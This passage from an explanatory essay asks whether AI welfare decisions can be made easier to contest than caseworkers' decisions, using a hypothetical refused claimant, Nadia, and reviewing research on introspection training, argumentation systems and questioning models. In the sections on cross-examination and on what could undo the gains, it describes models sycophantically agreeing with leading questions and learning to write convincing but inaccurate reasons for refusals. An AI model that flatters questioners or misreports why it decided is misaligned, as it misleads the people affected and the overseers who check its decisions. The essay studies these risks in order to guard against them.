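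The explanation doesn't have to come from the decision-maker either. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues that human decisions are easier to understand partly because we know the social norms behind them. If everyone in the office distrusts people who reapply, an investigator might learn this from the caseworker's colleagues even though she sincerely denies it. The paper uses this point against treating people and AI as equivalent, but it can also help the case for models. If we accept an investigator's explanation of the caseworker's decision, we should also accept an explanation of the model's decision that Nadia's adviser finds by rerunning the model.

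So there is a case for asking more of models than of people, but mainly for more access. The council can keep the exact version of the model that refused Nadia and let someone test it, which it can't do with a caseworker's state of mind. It makes less sense to require the model to describe its own workings more faithfully than any person could, especially if the council then uses the description instead of the test. For caseworkers, the nearest equivalent to testing would be specific written reasons and someone whose job is to compare them across claims.

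Walmsley (2020) goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, arguing that a person can dispute a decision as wrong or unfair without knowing how the system reached it, so contestability may be a reasonable alternative where transparency is impossible. He suggests three ways to provide it: a person can review the system's output, developers can ask users during development whether its decisions seem accurate and fair, and the system can learn from the errors that successful challenges reveal.

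This works well for the missed exemption, but Nadia can't dispute a note's influence if she has no reason to suspect it. Walmsley recognises a related difficulty, that an organisation can usually find a plausible defence of one discriminatory decision, while statistics can reveal a pattern across many. Human reviewers may also be slow and have biases of their own.

Individual appeals often fail to help people who never appealed, as happened under Robodebt. If the model learned from challenges, Nadia's win could change how it applied the exemption, and those people might benefit too. Walmsley's everyday example is a music service that learns from the songs people reject. He notes that the comparison is imperfect, because a defendant contesting a risk score and the state that uses it want different things. Nearly everyone the council refuses wants support, so a model that learned from every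 complaint would learn to grant every claim. The council should use only the challenges an independent reviewer has upheld and a sample of those the reviewer has rejected.

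## Could models become easier to contest than people?

A developer can retrain a model or change the system around it, whereas a council can't rebuild how its caseworkers think. Some researchers are training models to report more accurately what influenced their answers. Others are building systems that calculate each decision from arguments people can inspect and change. Still others propose cross-examining a model much as a lawyer would a witness.

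### Training a model to report on itself

Nadia most needs to know whether the council would have refused her without the old note. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to answer questions like this. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions that contained a hint, then removed the hint to see whether the answer changed. They used the results as the correct answers to a training question about what would happen without the hint. They did the same with moral judgements and refusals to help.

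Training changes a model, however, so by the end its behaviour may no longer match the examples. The researchers penalised such changes but couldn't prevent them all. A model that had only learned to imitate the examples would therefore describe its old behaviour. But where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's reports matched the new behaviour, which no training example had described, 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed much more, and its reports matched the old behaviour better than the new.

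To find out why, the researchers copied the model's internal values from one question into another. Changes that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its report, with a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that the model used some of the same computation for both. They also taught a model to answer nonsense questions without giving it any examples of how to explain those answers. It still correctly reported what removing the hint would do 90.5% of the time.

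This would be useful to a council whose supplier keeps updating its model, because the reports might stay accurate after an update. But the researchers trained and tested each model on a single kind of influence, and they always named that influence in the question. Nadia could ask about the note only if she already knew about it, and rerunning the model without the note would then give her better evidence than its report.

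### Accurate for the wrong reason

A report can accurately describe a process without coming from it. Atkinson and colleagues call a report "grounded" when it comes from the process it describes, and use "introspection" only for reports that are both accurate and grounded.

Ordinary training can produce accurate reports that aren't grounded in the signals they describe. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report internal signals, such as the activity of a single unit. The reports were accurate on new text, but when the researchers overwrote the unit's value, most reports didn't change to match. The models had learned to infer the value from other signals that usually accompany it, much as a doctor might guess a patient's temperature from a flushed face.

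Including overwritten values in the training fixed most of this problem. The reports also became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the skill didn't carry over to units left out of the training. Nobody knows which units, if any, correspond to distrusting Nadia because of an old refusal.

Where a model stores what it learns may also matter. Atkinson and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B reported its preferences much more accurately when training could alter only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suspect that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing language abilities to use it. They also compared the parts of the model used for choosing with those used for reporting. This comparison can't yet confirm that an individual model's reports are accurate, but it would work even if nobody could read the language they were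 written in.

Models may have little access to their own states without special training. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal values of eight open models in some runs but not others, then asked the models whether anything had changed. The score is the chance that a model rates an altered run as more likely to have changed than an untouched one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored 0.5007. After training for the task, one model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 untouched runs in a new test. A simple classifier could also usually detect the change from the models' internal values, so the information was present even though their original answers didn't reflect it.

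*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result on a different task. The researchers disturbed a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. With no training in self-report, OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time when the disturbance entered at the first layer, but only 37.7% when it entered six layers later.

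However, the disturbance was four times the size of the model's typical internal activity. A classifier could locate it 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights. A model might therefore pass by detecting an obvious trace, and the influence of an old note is unlikely to be as obvious.

A model's report on its own behaviour may help someone challenge a decision even if the report isn't strictly introspection. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes training models to report behaviours they have learned, and leaves open whether they introspect. If the council's model reported that it tends to refuse people who reapply, Nadia's adviser would have a specific claim to test.

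### Calculating a decision from arguments

Another approach takes the final decision away from the language model. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores each from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then combines the scores.

Suppose the council's rules exempt a back payment only while the applicant still has the money, and the council uses such a system to check this. The claim is "Nadia still has her £2,000 back payment", and it starts with a strength of 0.5. The model writes two arguments:

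- Her award letter shows that she received the £2,000 (support, 0.6).
- She has since withdrawn more than £2,000, so she has spent it (attack, 0.9).

When the attack is stronger than the support, the formula is

strength = start − start × (attack − support) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.35

This is below 0.5, so the system rejects the claim, counts all £7,400 and refuses her. Nadia then shows that her wages covered most of the withdrawals, and a reviewer cuts the attack's score to 0.5. The support is now stronger, so the formula becomes

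strength = start + (1 − start) × (support − attack) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.55

The system now exempts the £2,000, counts £5,400 and grants her claim. If the reviewer had cut the attack only to 0.7, the result would have been 0.45 and she would still have lost.

Nadia could instead add her point about wages as a new argument against the attack. If that argument had a score of 0.8, the attack's score would fall to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.18, and her claim's score would rise to 0.71.

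Freedman and colleagues proved that weakening an attack never lowers the claim's strength under this formula. No one can guarantee that a model will respond as predictably to an objection in ordinary conversation.

Correcting a mistake in one person's case can also improve decisions in other people's cases. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) have a model write general arguments from policy documents, then reuse them in every case where they apply. They tested this on treatment recommendations for 360 invented patients with an aggressive brain tumour. After finding mistakes in one patient's recommendations, they adjusted some scores and clarified two definitions. Across all the patients, the share of recommendations that matched a standard reviewed by an oncologist rose from 80.1% to 87.8%.

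The researchers knew the right answers when they chose what to change, so a real challenger might not do as well. But Robodebt had no such mechanism.

### Who wrote the arguments?

The explanation is faithful to the final calculation, because the formula uses only the arguments and their scores. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the 0.35. But a language model wrote the arguments and chose the scores, and the calculation doesn't show why the model gave the attack 0.9. The old note may have led it to treat Nadia's withdrawals as more suspicious. She can dispute the score, but to find out whether the note affected it, someone would have to rerun the scoring without the note.

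Dejl and colleagues' system reduces this risk, because its model scores the arguments before it reads anyone's file. It then reads the file only to extract the facts that the arguments depend on. If the rules don't cover old refusals, there should be nowhere to record one. But the note could still affect how the model extracts the other facts, such as whether Nadia has spent her back payment.

The scores may also be poor. *Belief Engine* (2026) compares a language model's scores for 97 arguments with people's ratings of their quality and reports a correlation of only 0.089. A separate classifier reached a correlation of 0.720 on a slightly larger set. The language model did, however, correctly identify which side 94 of the 97 arguments supported. Language models also struggled in *ArgBench* (2026) to score how reasonable arguments were and to detect fallacies.

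Another problem is that repeating an argument can strengthen a claim. In the *Belief Engine* test, the model split 20 of 100 single arguments into several claims. The formula in Nadia's example treats every supporting argument as separate evidence, so three versions of one argument, each scored at 0.6, would have a combined strength of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.936. That would outweigh the original attack and raise her claim to about 0.52, so she would win without any new evidence.

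Even the starting strength needs a justification. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) explains that the framework doesn't determine it and that the final strengths are not calibrated probabilities, so a result of 0.55 doesn't mean there is a 55% chance that Nadia still has the money.

In a test on medical claims by Freedman and colleagues, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when it answered directly. The argument system, using one argument on each side, was right 83% of the time when GPT-4o also chose each claim's starting strength, but only 74% when every claim started at 0.5. Some of the system's accuracy therefore seems to have come from the model's unexplained first impression of each claim.

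*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to find which parts of such a structure matter most. The user chooses a desired result, and an algorithm adjusts the weights of the links between arguments until they produce it. This could show Nadia where to focus her challenge. An official who wanted a refusal could use the same method to find weights that produce one, so every change needs its own reason.

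People can argue in a structured way too. In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) propose a dialogue in which the organisation and the person affected take turns answering each other's arguments, and whoever runs out of strong enough answers loses. The person can dispute the facts, the choice of rule or how the organisation applied it. They treat both the organisation and its algorithm as black boxes, so a council could use the same procedure for a caseworker's decisions. However, the caseworker could still decide first and then choose arguments to fit.

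### Questioning a model like a witness

In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers argue that we cope with people's confabulation by testing what they tell us. We ask what they would do if the facts were different, and we point out contradictions. Chater and Myers suggest treating AI the same way.

Nadia's adviser could ask the model whether it would have refused her without the note, and whether it would refuse a man with £3,000 in savings and a past refusal. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. If they agree, he learns less, because the model can reread its earlier answers in the same conversation and stay consistent with them.

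He can prevent this by asking each question in a new conversation, which no lawyer can do with a human witness. But the answers might still agree because the model draws on the same plausible story each time about why councils refuse people. A new case is therefore a better test of an answer. If the model denies that it would refuse the man with £3,000, the adviser can submit a file like his and see whether the model refuses it.

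The training that Guo and colleagues used could make this questioning more productive. Their model's reports of how removing a hint would affect its answer were correct about 88% of the time. The adviser could ask such a model about every fact in a long file, then rerun the case without each fact reported as influential. He should also rerun it without a random sample of the other facts, in case the reports missed an influential one.

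Leading questions are risky because of sycophancy. If the adviser asks, "The old note counted against her, didn't it?", the model may agree even if the note had no effect. He could test for this by asking the same question about something harmless, such as Nadia's preference for letters over email. If the model agrees that this counted against her too, its answer about the note is very weak evidence that the note mattered.

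Chater and Myers warn that even a coherent and consistent system may be unreliable or deceptive. Their article proposes a method but doesn't report an experiment that tests it.

### Could training do the same for people?

Good questioning can help people as well. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with swapped photographs, but for some choices an interviewer helped people describe in detail how they had chosen. With this help, people noticed about 80% of the swaps. The interview may only have helped them remember the original photographs, without giving them more insight into their reasons.

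Adam Morris, who worked on the experiments with homes and with fictional characters, has proposed training introspection directly. He suggests that people may miss some of their own mental processes because their attention is elsewhere, much as people counting passes in a basketball video can miss someone in a gorilla suit. If so, practicing turning their attention inwards, perhaps through meditation, might help them notice more. This is still a hypothesis, and it would apply only to processes people can notice.

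A caseworker's trainer would also struggle to tell her when her account of a decision was right. The people training a model can rerun thousands of cases without the old note and use the results to grade the model's reports. Ferrara points out that no experimenter can set a specific internal state in a person and then ask about it. The trainer could show the caseworker the attribute weights fitted to her last 200 decisions, which might teach her about her habits but not whether the note decided Nadia's claim. Models therefore seem to have more room than people to improve their reports about single decisions.

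Training a model also benefits every copy of it, whereas the council would have to train each new caseworker. A new model may need fresh training too, but Guo and colleagues found that examples from one model could partly be used to train another. When they trained Qwen on examples that described Llama's behaviour, Qwen's reports still fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

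### What could undo the gains

Rewarding models for explanations that please readers is a risk, because readers can usually judge only how convincing an explanation seems. If explanations were scored by readers' ratings instead of by rerunning the model, the model could learn to write refusals that applicants accept, whether or not the stated reasons are accurate.

A model's self-reports may stay accurate even if a minority of its training examples are wrong. In one test, Guo and colleagues varied the share of training examples that accurately described the model's current behaviour. Its self-reports tracked that behaviour when at least 70% of the examples were accurate, but stopped doing so at 60% or below. The inaccurate examples were random, whereas flattering explanations would all be wrong in a similar way, which might make them easier to learn. A council that turns to self-reports as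 written reasoning reveals less should first ask for reruns to confirm them.

When one system makes every decision, it can repeat the same error in all of them. The versions of the system that Dejl and colleagues tested matched the medical standard between 44% and 88% of the time. The researchers think the results probably varied this much because a flaw in the general arguments affects every later recommendation.

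Suppose 300 people a year qualify for housing support only because of the exemption. If a tenth of the caseworkers overlook it, the council refuses about 30 of those people and pays the rest. Nadia could cite someone it paid as evidence that the council had treated her differently. If the council relies on a single model that fails to apply the exemption, it refuses all 300, and she has no such case to cite.

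But an error that affects more people is also more likely to be discovered. If each person has an independent 1% chance of finding and proving the error, the chance that at least one of 30 people succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. With 300 people, it is about 95%. One success could then help everyone if the council corrects the shared system and reopens the old cases. The council should test the correction on past claims first, because a change that fixes Nadia's case could cause new errors in others.

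A reviewer built on the same model might never find the mistake. Suppose the first model and the reviewer each miss the exemption in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it in 1% of cases. If the reviewer repeats 80% of the first model's mistakes, both miss it in 8%. An argument system can have the same weakness when one model both writes and scores the arguments, because a model that overlooks the exemption won't write an argument about it.

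Freedman and colleagues suggest combining several language models, but different models' errors may not be independent. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared many models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The council can measure this by adding some of the first model's wrong refusals to a reviewer's test appeals. It should give the same files to a second caseworker, because she and the first caseworker may have learned from the same colleagues to overlook the exemption.
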